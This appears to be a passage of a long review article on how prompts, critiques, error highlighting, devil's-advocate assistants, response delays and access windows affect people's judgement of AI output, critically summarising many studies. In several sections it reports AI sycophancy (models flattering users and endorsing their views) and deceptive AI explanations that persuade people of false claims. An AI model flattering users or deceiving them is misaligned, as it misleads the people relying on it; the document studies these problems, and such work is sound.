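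The people who answered the assumptions prompt also had the lowest underreliance, and the group with no prompt had the highest, but none of the differences in underreliance were significant. If the prompt did reduce both overreliance and underreliance, it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas many other frictions just make people more sceptical.

### Two readings of the mixed model

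These tests treated every judgement as independent, but each participant judged five plans, and someone who reads one carelessly will probably read the next carelessly too. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between people and between tasks, but the percentages it produced are confusing.

| | Rank for accuracy in the raw data | "Accuracy" in the mixed model |
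|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% |
| No prompt | 3rd | 52% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% |

The model's percentages probably count wrong judgements, not right ones. If they counted right judgements, the assumptions prompt would be the worst of the four and the order would be exactly the reverse of that in the raw data, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. The percentages are also higher for the tasks with planted errors, where people were in fact less accurate.

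On that reading, people misjudged 33% of the plans with the assumptions prompt and 52% with no prompt, which would be a large benefit. One test in the model supports this difference (p = 0.002), but another, adjusted for multiple comparisons, does not (p = 0.33). The adjusted test also gives stronger evidence that the assumptions prompt differed from the combined prompts (p = 0.06), although that gap is only half as large and the groups were about the same size. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the safest conclusion is that the assumptions prompt did better than the what-if prompt and may have done better than no prompt.

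The researchers also counted how often people changed their rating of the AI's work after the prompt. In the raw data, people were significantly more likely to change their rating with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt, but the difference was not significant in the mixed model. Even a significant difference would be weak evidence of better judgement, because people can change a correct rating to a wrong one.

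### Explanations turned into questions

Explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged news headlines or trivia after an AI had called each one true or false, with or without a reason. Deceptive systems that gave reasons convinced people more than honest ones did.

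An earlier idea was to turn the explanation into a question, so that the user has to complete the reasoning. The assistant would ask the boiler owner whether a boiler's age alone shows that it will soon fail, rather than telling them that it doesn't. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023). According to *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), explanations framed as questions improved people's logical discernment more than those framed as statements.

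Logical discernment is the ability to tell whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given for it. Checking an answer also means checking whether those reasons are true. The owner might correctly decide that the argument about the boiler's age is weak and still not notice that the assistant has the age wrong.

A newer experiment on fact-checking offers less support for asking questions. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. After giving a first answer, participants could request advice in one of eight styles and then change their answer. The styles included a direct verdict, a step-by-step explanation of the reasoning, and Socratic questions about missing evidence. The step-by-step explanation and the direct verdict were associated with the largest gains in accuracy.

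This is compatible with the earlier result. The researchers wrote the direct verdicts from evidence they knew to be correct, so people who believed them did well. With a less reliable assistant, a question might be safer because it gives the user less to copy. The comparison is also rough, because each style was tested on a different set of five claims, and some sets may have left more room for improvement than others.

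Two of the styles were deliberately unreliable, but even these modestly improved accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that when people detect bad advice, they examine the claim more closely. But participants learned after each claim whether they had been right, and a picture of an animal identified each style. Some may have worked out which animals marked the unreliable styles and chosen the opposite of what those styles advised, which is easy when the only options are "true" and "false".

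### Critiques attached to AI suggestions

A written critique gives users objections they would otherwise have to think up themselves. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposed designing AI as a "provocateur" that critiques people's work. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) described a prototype with built-in critiques. It did not settle when the critiques should appear or what form they should take.

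Drosos and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tested these critiques, which they call provocations. They asked 24 spreadsheet users to shortlist either charity grants that would help children or bad films for a family film night. The AI suggested factors for ranking the options, such as how specific a grant proposal was. For half the participants, each factor came with a critique of one or two sentences, such as a warning that a detailed proposal does not guarantee success. Participants could ignore the critiques, so this was a weaker intervention than a question they had to answer.

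According to the abstract, provocations "can induce critical and metacognitive thinking" (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). The main evidence for this is what participants said as they worked. One had not considered that a new charity might have had no chance to build a track record, and another decided to search for a wider range of keywords. The comparison between the two groups supports the claim much less.

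| | With critiques | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of film shortlists (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Actions taken in the interface | 155 | 152 |
| Score on a reflective thinking questionnaire | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Considered that the AI could be wrong (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The shortlists were more varied with critiques, but not significantly so. Greater variety would matter to an organisation worried that AI makes everyone's work alike. Only the last difference in the table was significant, and it was the opposite of the intended effect, as people who had seen a critique of every suggestion were less likely to report considering that the AI might be wrong. They also agreed more that the system provided security.

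Drosos and colleagues take this as a sign that people may have relied too much on the critiques. If a system points out one weakness in each suggestion, users may assume it has checked for others, much as clarifying questions may have reassured participants in Zheng and colleagues' study. The evidence is weak because the researchers compared the groups on more than 30 questionnaire items, and one or two would probably differ by chance. The study also could not measure overreliance, because the shortlists had no right answer.

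The interviews are more useful for learning when people would ignore a critique. Several participants said they would pay less attention if they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant. One usually skipped "fluff" warning text and expected to skip any critique that gave them nothing to act on. Another complained that some critiques stated the obvious. Participants who knew the subject had often already thought of the objection.

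*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) proposes making critiques less vague by tailoring them to a particular field. Its evidence comes from observations and user feedback on two tools, so it doesn't show whether tailored critiques help people catch more errors. It also says earlier work showed that such interventions can increase users' scrutiny in shortlisting, a stronger claim than Drosos and colleagues' comparisons support.

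### Highlighting possible errors

A field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture gives stronger evidence that pointing to possible errors helps. It involved 140 of the firm's research professionals (Fortune, 2024). They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could use as much or as little of a ChatGPT draft as they liked, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*.

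One group got the draft without any marks. Another saw possible errors in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The last group saw both, plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
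| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than those with it, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. Highlighting the correct text as well took much more time and had no apparent benefit. It may have drawn people's attention to passages that didn't need it.

The article presents the experiment as evidence that friction improves accuracy without significantly increasing the time a task takes. This was true only of the version without purple highlighting. It is also debatable whether friction caused the improvement, because the marks showed people where the likely errors were, and a list of missing information leaves them little to check. Surprisingly, people with this list still missed nearly half of the omissions. Their final summaries were 60% to 80%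 identical to ChatGPT's text.

The researchers left some of the planted errors unhighlighted. Results for these errors could have shown whether highlighting made people read more carefully in general, but the article does not report them separately. People may have checked the orange passages and trusted everything else. If so, highlighting would help them catch only the errors it marked. Algorithms and people together produced the marks for this hypothetical tool, and an automatic tool might miss more errors.

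The article also doesn't report how often people removed correct statements because they were highlighted in orange. Highlighting can make people doubt correct answers too, as it may have in Bo and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the question may matter more than the pause

Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of question matters, not just the time it takes to answer. The assumptions and what-if prompts both interrupted people and made them think about the plan, but overreliance differed between the two prompts. People who had to answer both did more work and were no more accurate than those who answered only the assumptions prompt.

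The faulty plan for the app report shows how the wording could matter. One step told the AI to emphasise the positives. If the user has to say what that step assumes, an obvious answer is that most of the reviews are positive, which the user can check against the reviews. A user who has to say what would happen if the step failed might answer that the report would sound too negative, which makes the faulty step look useful. That user would also have to pick this step as the most critical one before thinking about it.

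Interviews with 12 other participants fit this account. While reviewing the app report, one participant skimmed the draft and didn't know where to start checking. The assumptions prompt led them back to a particular step, where they noticed the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the material. Several people treated the what-if prompt as a general request to double-check the plan, and one said it interrupted their thinking.

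However, the two prompts also differed in how specific they were. The assumptions prompt included suggested answers about each step, which GPT-4o had written, while the what-if prompt used the same template for every task. People may have done better with the assumptions prompt because it gave them more specific information, rather than because of the kind of thinking it required. To find out, researchers could write equally specific what-if questions and add a group that just waits for the same length of time.

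The suggested answers also show a limit of the approach. If the model that made the mistake also writes the questions, it may miss the same problem again. A question about the steps in a plan also won't easily reveal that a step is missing.

Other evidence on content is mixed. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people's skills improved more when explanations contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. This suggests that addressing a user's likely mistake helps. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, the researchers expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to help people decide when to agree with it, but the types of explanation did not differ as predicted.

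The 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests that a pause may also help on its own, but that wait came before the advice, when people could still work on the problem themselves. Extra time is less likely to help once they have read a plausible answer, unless they know what to look for.

### Why users' ratings mislead

Ghosh and colleagues write in their abstract that people found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, even though it reduced overreliance less. Their results don't clearly support the claim about helpfulness, because the difference in helpfulness ratings was not significant. In the interviews, where each person tried both prompts, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt.

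The mismatch is clearer when the two prompts are combined. People rated the combination significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with any other group. They may have taken the extra effort as a sign that they had checked thoroughly. A poor check can feel as successful as a good one because people usually don't find out about the errors they miss.

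Ratings can also miss a real benefit. At Accenture, people who were shown highlighting caught more errors and omissions than those who weren't, but they were no more likely to say they knew what kinds of error to look for. The highlighting also did not significantly change their trust in language models or their willingness to use them.

Users often prefer a style for reasons other than accuracy. Participants in Sabouri and colleagues' study most liked the style that offered plausible but tangential context, although it was not among the most accurate. They least liked the one that offered competing interpretations, largely because it seemed to take too long.

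*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gave the same warning about AI explanations before chatbots were common. Ratings and performance do sometimes match. In one of its experiments, people who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than those who saw only its recommendations, and they also got more answers right (74% against 68%). But a designer can't tell from ratings alone whether they match performance. Ratings can help predict whether people will put up with a prompt.

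## Assistants that argue against the user's view

Sometimes the user starts with a mistaken belief. Suppose the boiler owner types, "I'm sure a new boiler will pay for itself within three years." The assistant can agree and help plan the purchase, or it can argue against the owner's view.

Designers add this kind of challenge mainly to counter sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give users the answers they want to hear. In an example from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer will probably get a yes, and so will someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Sycophancy comes partly from training on human feedback, since people often prefer replies that agree with them.

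*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

An assistant can disagree in several ways. It could give the owner a counterargument, for example that the fuel savings probably won't cover the price in three years. It could present the best arguments for both replacement and repair. Or it could use Socratic questioning, asking what the owner is assuming about gas prices without arguing for either option.

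A devil's advocate opposes whatever the user or the group currently believes. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes an instruction for a model to play this role when a group is choosing between applicants. The model must identify the group's favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts. The instruction is the same whether or not the group has chosen badly.

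### Changing minds in either direction

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, showed how easily a counterargument can change a moral judgement. They gave 56 younger and 74 older adults two versions of the trolley problem. In one, pulling a switch would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. In the other, saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate, watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and judged again.

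About a third of participants reversed their judgement, 32% on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. Older adults did so more often than younger ones (39% against 23% on the switch, 41% against 32% on the footbridge), but the overall difference between the age groups was not quite significant. On the footbridge, older adults who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't. Tamura and colleagues suggest that the older adults who reversed may have used the argument to avoid some difficult thinking. Unfamiliarity with language models could also explain the age difference, since only 12% of the older adults had used one before, compared with 84% of the younger ones.

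These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so changing an answer can't count as correcting it. The researchers prepared arguments for both sides and showed each person the one that opposed their first answer. Two people who started with opposite views could have swapped them. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without seeing an argument, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

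Where a right answer exists, a challenge to every user helps only if it corrects more people than it misleads. For a true-or-false question, let *p* be the share of users who start out right, *w* the share of wrong users whom the challenge corrects, and *r* the share of right users whom it misleads. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*w* − *pr*

If 80% of users start out right, challenging their views improves overall accuracy only if it changes the minds of users who are wrong at more than four times the rate of users who are right.

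Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

Participants gave a first answer, then discussed the claim with GPT-4o over three rounds. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one side, which was the correct side about half the time. In others, two advisers argued for opposite sides. The table shows the results of the single-adviser sessions.

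| | Started right and stayed right | Started wrong and ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser supported the person's first answer | 90% | 19% |
| Adviser opposed the person's first answer | 49% | 75% |

People were more willing to change their minds when the opposing adviser was correct. But about half of those who had started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. Because most people had started out right, accuracy with the opposing adviser fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. With an adviser that took the person's side, accuracy rose slightly, from 60.0% to 61.3%.

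The formula implies that opposing everyone would have helped only if fewer than about 60% of people had started out right. An assistant that always opposes well-informed users mostly argues for false claims, as it did in 140 of the 223 sessions in this experiment.

### What a second side adds

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. Most of the advantage of having two advisers came from people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, the difference between two advisers and one was not significant.

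The published results imply that debates misled 13% of the mainstream participants who had started out right, while single advisers misled 36%. The two formats corrected almost the same share of those who had started out wrong, 43% and 42%. So the second adviser mainly protected people from being talked out of correct answers.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Stating 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing a single adviser.

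However, a real assistant wouldn't choose its side at random. If people responded to a single adviser as they did in the table, one that was right about 70% of the time would make them as accurate as the debate did, and a more reliable one would make them more accurate. The experiment therefore supports debate mainly for questions on which the assistant is often wrong or its reliability is unknown.

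One objection to two-sided answers is that they create false balance by making a settled question look open, and some evidence supports it. When mainstream participants were wrong, a single adviser who correctly opposed them corrected 78% of them, while debates corrected 43%. Hearing the false side as well seems to have kept many people from changing their minds. However, someone who needs advice usually can't tell whether a lone adviser is right, which is a reason to present both sides. But when the evidence is clear and the assistant has it, staging a debate reduces accuracy for no good reason.

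### Questions without a case

An assistant that only asks Socratic questions avoids arguing for a falsehood because it takes no position. Chen and Gero did not test whether their question-only chatbot improved accuracy, but Sabouri and colleagues found no significant improvement from Socratic questions in their fact-checking study. People also took 18 seconds longer per claim than with a direct verdict.

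The questions led people to change their answers, but changes towards the right answer outnumbered changes away from it by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 56 when the assistant gave a direct verdict. For example, in response to the claim that Phil Knight, a founder of Nike, had created the sportswear company ASICS, the assistant asked how the two companies were connected. Someone who doesn't know may start to doubt their answer, but the question gives them little help in working out whether the claim is true.

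A style that raised competing interpretations, again mostly as questions, didn't significantly improve accuracy either. Debate also put opposing views to people but did better, perhaps because Rahman and colleagues' advisers cited evidence and answered follow-up questions, while these hints offered very little to weigh. The two studies used different claims, so this is only a plausible explanation.

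People became more confident after every style of advice, including Socratic questions, which counts against the idea that questioning makes people humbler. An earlier experiment, *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024), found that a chatbot with suggestive answers made people spend longer on their decisions and mention more points of view, but neither outcome shows that they decided better.

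### Devil's advocates in groups

Groups have long used devil's advocates to stop members from agreeing too quickly. But people argue less convincingly for views they don't hold, and they may worry about being disliked for disagreeing. An AI system can take the role without that worry.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an LLM devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 small groups (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case, members could revise their predictions, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

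In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as devil's advocate, opposing either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's prediction. For each target, one version posted three short critiques at the start, while an interactive version took part throughout. After every message, the interactive version checked whether the writer was analysing the case, then whether they agreed with the position it had to oppose. It replied with a one- or two-sentence challenge only if both were true.

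Of the four designs compared with the control group, only the interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because one narrowly significant result in four comparisons could be due to chance. None of the designs significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of RiskComp's wrong predictions.

Opposing the group's own majority had no significant effect on accuracy, though only 17 groups had the interactive version. Opposing RiskComp had a better chance of helping, because RiskComp was right on only about 56% of the cases. An advocate that opposed it was therefore right nearly half the time. The model, GPT-3.5, sometimes repeated the same argument until people ignored it, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". A current model would probably argue better than one this old, but better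 arguments would also be more persuasive when the group was right.

The groups with the interactive advocate against RiskComp did best, but their members rated their performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for those who got only the opening critiques of RiskComp. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an advocate did (3.8 versus 4.4). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable.

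An assistant that argues against a group's view may have social benefits even if decisions don't improve. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups with unequal power. One junior member who disagreed with the others felt less alone when the AI system disagreed too, but another thought it was better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same.

### Sustained opposition to a plan

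A challenge can expose problems that a plan's author missed, even though a plan usually has no single right answer. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their work on their own. Another 15 followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The last 15 received two rounds of four deliberately blunt objections from an AI agent, written from the point of view of residents or city staff.

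| | Own review | Written steps | AI opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| New ideas added | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The AI opponent and the written steps both led to significantly more editing and reconsideration than a student's own review, and the AI opponent did not significantly outperform the written steps on either. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having to consider who would object, which written instructions can prompt just as well. The AI opponent's advantage was that its objections were specific. One student had planned a chatbot to resolve all questions online. After the AI opponent pointed out that some older residents might not use a smartphone or computer, the student changed the chatbot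 to pass conversations on to the city's call centre.

That looks like an improvement, but nobody independent judged the designs, so the study can't show whether the edits made them better overall. It also can't show whether the agent talked students out of good ideas. About half of the tags students attached to its objections were "useful" and about a quarter were "not useful", which suggests they didn't accept everything.

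Students could also tell the agent which decisions to leave alone, and 11 of the 15 used this to protect ideas they had settled on, such as using AI or a chatbot. This control makes constant criticism easier to bear, but it also lets people protect the assumptions they are most attached to, which may be the ones that most need a challenge. Several students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested", but Han and Martelaro warn that simulated objections are no substitute for asking real residents.

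### Annoyance and perceived bias

People usually prefer an assistant that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people in the first experiment had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views on gun control, questioned another group's views, and had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

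*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 points more extreme and the disagreeing one made them 2.3 points less extreme. Agreement also raised certainty by 4.0 points. Rathje and colleagues report that disagreement lowered certainty and that people consistently preferred the agreeing chatbots. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so an ordinary chatbot may have a smaller effect than one built to flatter.

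These changes are small, and they don't show whether people's views became more accurate. Gun control involves values as well as facts, and a moderate opinion isn't necessarily better founded. Making someone less certain is a loss if they had good reasons to be certain.

People also viewed the disagreeing chatbots as highly biased and the agreeing ones as unbiased. The disagreeing chatbots were biased, since they had instructions to take the other side, but the agreeing ones were just as one-sided. An assistant that presents both sides might seem less biased than one that only opposes the user.

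In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts while others only validated or disagreed. The agreeing and disagreeing chatbots had different effects on how extreme people's views were only when they offered facts, whereas people's enjoyment depended on validation. A warm assistant that gives facts against the user's view might therefore keep most of the effect while annoying users less, but the experiment did not test that combination.

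A three-week study suggests that people don't come to value an assistant's disagreement with longer use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. People given the challenging assistant consistently felt less understood than those given the sycophantic one, found their assistant less helpful and were less inclined to act on its advice, which could limit how much its objections help.

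The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without taking sides, but after three weeks its users were no more intellectually humble than users of the sycophantic assistant. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and a majority (54.6%) chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. Personal advice rarely has a right answer that can be checked, so neither study shows whether they were correct.

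### Developers' guidance on disagreement

AI companies have published rules on when their models should disagree with users. OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025. That version said the assistant should not change its position just to agree with the user, and should give the same facts however the user phrased the question. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should give honest opinions, even unwelcome ones, and should point out when a plan seems mistaken but respect the user's decision. The model should also be balanced on contested political questions, though not where the evidence is clear.

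Under these rules, the model should disagree when it has grounds to, whereas a devil's advocate disagrees regardless. Rahman and colleagues' results favour the developers' approach, since the opposing adviser corrected most people when it was right and misled about half when it was wrong. The approach depends on the model correctly identifying when it is right, which is hardest to ensure on the questions where users most need help.

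Telling a model to disagree is also not enough to make it disagree well. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an explicit instruction against sycophancy. The instruction made Llama models agree even more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree than they were without it.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) describes similar problems with prompts that told models to challenge the premises of a request for advice. The models sometimes challenged a superficial premise and blamed the person asking. In response to two questions about relationships, human advisers pointed out that the relationship was toxic, while the models encouraged the person to be more accepting of their boyfriend's behaviour.

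### Turning a statement into a question

Changing the request before the model answers it can also reduce sycophancy. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, compares how models respond to questions and to statements with the same content. The boiler owner could ask, "Will a new boiler pay for itself within three years?" or write, "I'm convinced that a new boiler will pay for itself within three years."

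The UK AI Security Institute's research summary *Ask Don't Tell* reports sycophancy results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. The models showed almost no sycophancy when replying to questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher on the sycophancy scale when replying to statements. Sycophancy increased with the user's apparent certainty, from a plain statement to "I believe" to "I am convinced". It was also higher when the request used the first person than when it described what "the user believes". GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than the two newer models.

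The researchers then had models turn statements into questions before answering. In one version, a single model did both steps. In the other, a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on the question. The second version reduced sycophancy the most, but both worked substantially better than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

A separate step can rewrite the user's message as a neutral question, which keeps the user's opinion from the model that gives the advice. This adds no friction for the user, who types the same message and has nothing extra to read or answer. It also avoids the main fault of a devil's advocate, because the model can still conclude that the user was right. The approach fits the earlier finding by Everett and colleagues that an assistant's diagnoses drifted towards the doctor's once it had seen them.

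However, the study did not measure the replies' effect on people. Other language models scored the replies for sycophancy, the requests were artificial single messages, and the topics had no clear factual answer. So the study doesn't show that the replies became more accurate or that users would judge them better. Someone who is already convinced may skim a balanced answer for the parts that support their view, while a direct challenge might at least get their attention.

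Rewriting can also lose information. If the owner is convinced because an engineer has found a cracked heat exchanger, the rewritten question should still mention the crack. The rewriting model has to remove the user's conviction while keeping the reasons behind it, and a user's message often mixes the two.

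## Delays, timed access and time limits

Some designs control timing without changing the AI's answer. The user has nothing extra to read or write, but has to wait or hurry. The table separates four such controls, which are easy to confuse.

| Control | What the boiler owner might experience | What it should do to thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the answer | The recommendation appears 20 seconds after the question | Leave time to think while there is no answer to lean on |
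| Access window | The chatbot is available only for the last ten minutes of a half-hour spent on the decision | Determine whether the owner's ideas or the chatbot's come first |
| Time limit | The owner has 60 seconds to accept or reject the recommendation | Cut checking short |
| Session cap or break reminder | After an hour, a message suggests stopping for a while | Reduce total use, with little effect on how the owner judges any one answer |

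The last column is only a prediction. Much depends on whether the owner already has an answer when the waiting or hurrying starts.

### Waiting for the answer

Software designers have traditionally treated waiting as purely a drawback. By the usual guidelines, a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second keeps the user's train of thought going, and attention drifts after about ten seconds. In one experiment with a tool for exploring data, adding just half a second to every action made people explore less of the data and notice less in it.

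Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, review this history and test whether it still holds for chatbots. They gave 240 people three short tasks with GPT-4o. Half the participants created something, such as a slogan. The others gave advice, for example by improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming a full-time artist. The chatbot's replies started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then appeared at the same speed for everyone. The same model wrote all the replies, so a longer wait did not mean a better answer.

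People nevertheless rated the replies as more thoughtful after 9 seconds (6.09 out of 7) or 20 seconds (6.11) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also rated them more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but usefulness after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The differences were small, and the other five ratings, including trust and clarity, did not change significantly with the delay.

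The delay had no significant effect on what people did. They sent about as many prompts, and copied and pasted about as often, whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. Their reported workload did not change either. The wait improved people's opinion of the answer, with no sign that they worked harder on it. However, the logs could not record careful reading, and the researchers planted no errors, so the study could have missed a small effect on checking.

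The participants' comments suggest that few used the delay to think. Of the 140 who noticed a delay and described its effect, about 45% said it made little or no difference and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. One person wondered whether their internet connection had failed. Only five people, all with the 9-second wait, described doing something useful in the meantime, such as rereading the instructions or planning the next question. A few changed how they prompted the AI. One person with the 20-second wait put as much information as possible into the first prompt to avoid sending another.

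An earlier experiment by Park and colleagues (2019), which used a deliberately slow algorithm, seems more encouraging. According to *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), the slow algorithm made people spend longer on their own decision before its prediction arrived. Tan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a delay can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, which would improve reliance. They also cite it as evidence that people take slowness for deliberation and so judge slower advice to be more accurate or trustworthy, which could make reliance worse.

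Which effect is larger may depend on what the user is doing during the wait. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants had a picture of a meal to examine during the 30-second wait. Someone who has just asked a chatbot for a slogan has delegated the work and may see no reason to start it themselves.

Slowness also doesn't always impress people. *Worth the Wait* (2026) describes two opposite accounts: speed suggests competence, or slowness suggests effort. It cites research by Efendić and colleagues, who found that people see a slow algorithm as making more effort but give it no credit, because they think prediction is easy for an algorithm. A pause might therefore improve people's opinion of a chatbot most on tasks they think are hard for it.

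A staged delay is an ethical problem because it can make a model seem to have reasoned about something when it hasn't. Users can't tell how long the computation really took. Tan and colleagues recommend being open about deliberate pauses or giving users control over them. They also suggest filling the pause with a question, such as what the user expects the answer to include. They did not test this, but it would at least give users something to think about and let them know what the wait was for.

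### Early, late or continuous access

An access window works over minutes instead of seconds, which is long enough for someone to read, form a view and write it down. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested access windows with 393 people, who imagined they were on a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants got seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

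Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for the essay task. A GPT-4o chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for made-up claims, repetition and writing errors.

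| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Final third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot first scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who had it last, and people who had it throughout scored about 0.6 higher. These effect sizes are rough, because they use a standard deviation for individual essay scores of about 2.9 points, which is implied by the published standard errors. Both differences were significant, but neither group did significantly better than people with no chatbot. The clearest result is therefore that late access is a poor choice when time is short. The late-access group got the chatbot with little more than three minutes left, and 38% of them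 described making little or no use of it.

With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people who had the chatbot from the start scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower than those who worked alone first or throughout. None of the differences between these essay scores was significant, although the abstract says that access from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time. The effect of access timing did depend on how much time people had (p < 0.001).

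The other measures provide better evidence of harm. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered about one document fewer than those who never had it, a significant difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They were also significantly worse at judging which documents were trustworthy (34% correct, compared with 44%). This test measures judgement more directly than the essay score does, and the result suggests that people who could always ask the chatbot paid less attention to where its information came from.

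The most informative comparison is between early and late access with 30 minutes, because both groups had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, and differed only in the order. Compared with people who had 10 minutes in total, the late group scored 3.9 points higher and the early group 0.7 points higher. The early group did not seem to benefit much from the 20 minutes they had to think after losing access. With the longer time, their essays contained only 0.3 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, compared with 1.8 more in the late group.

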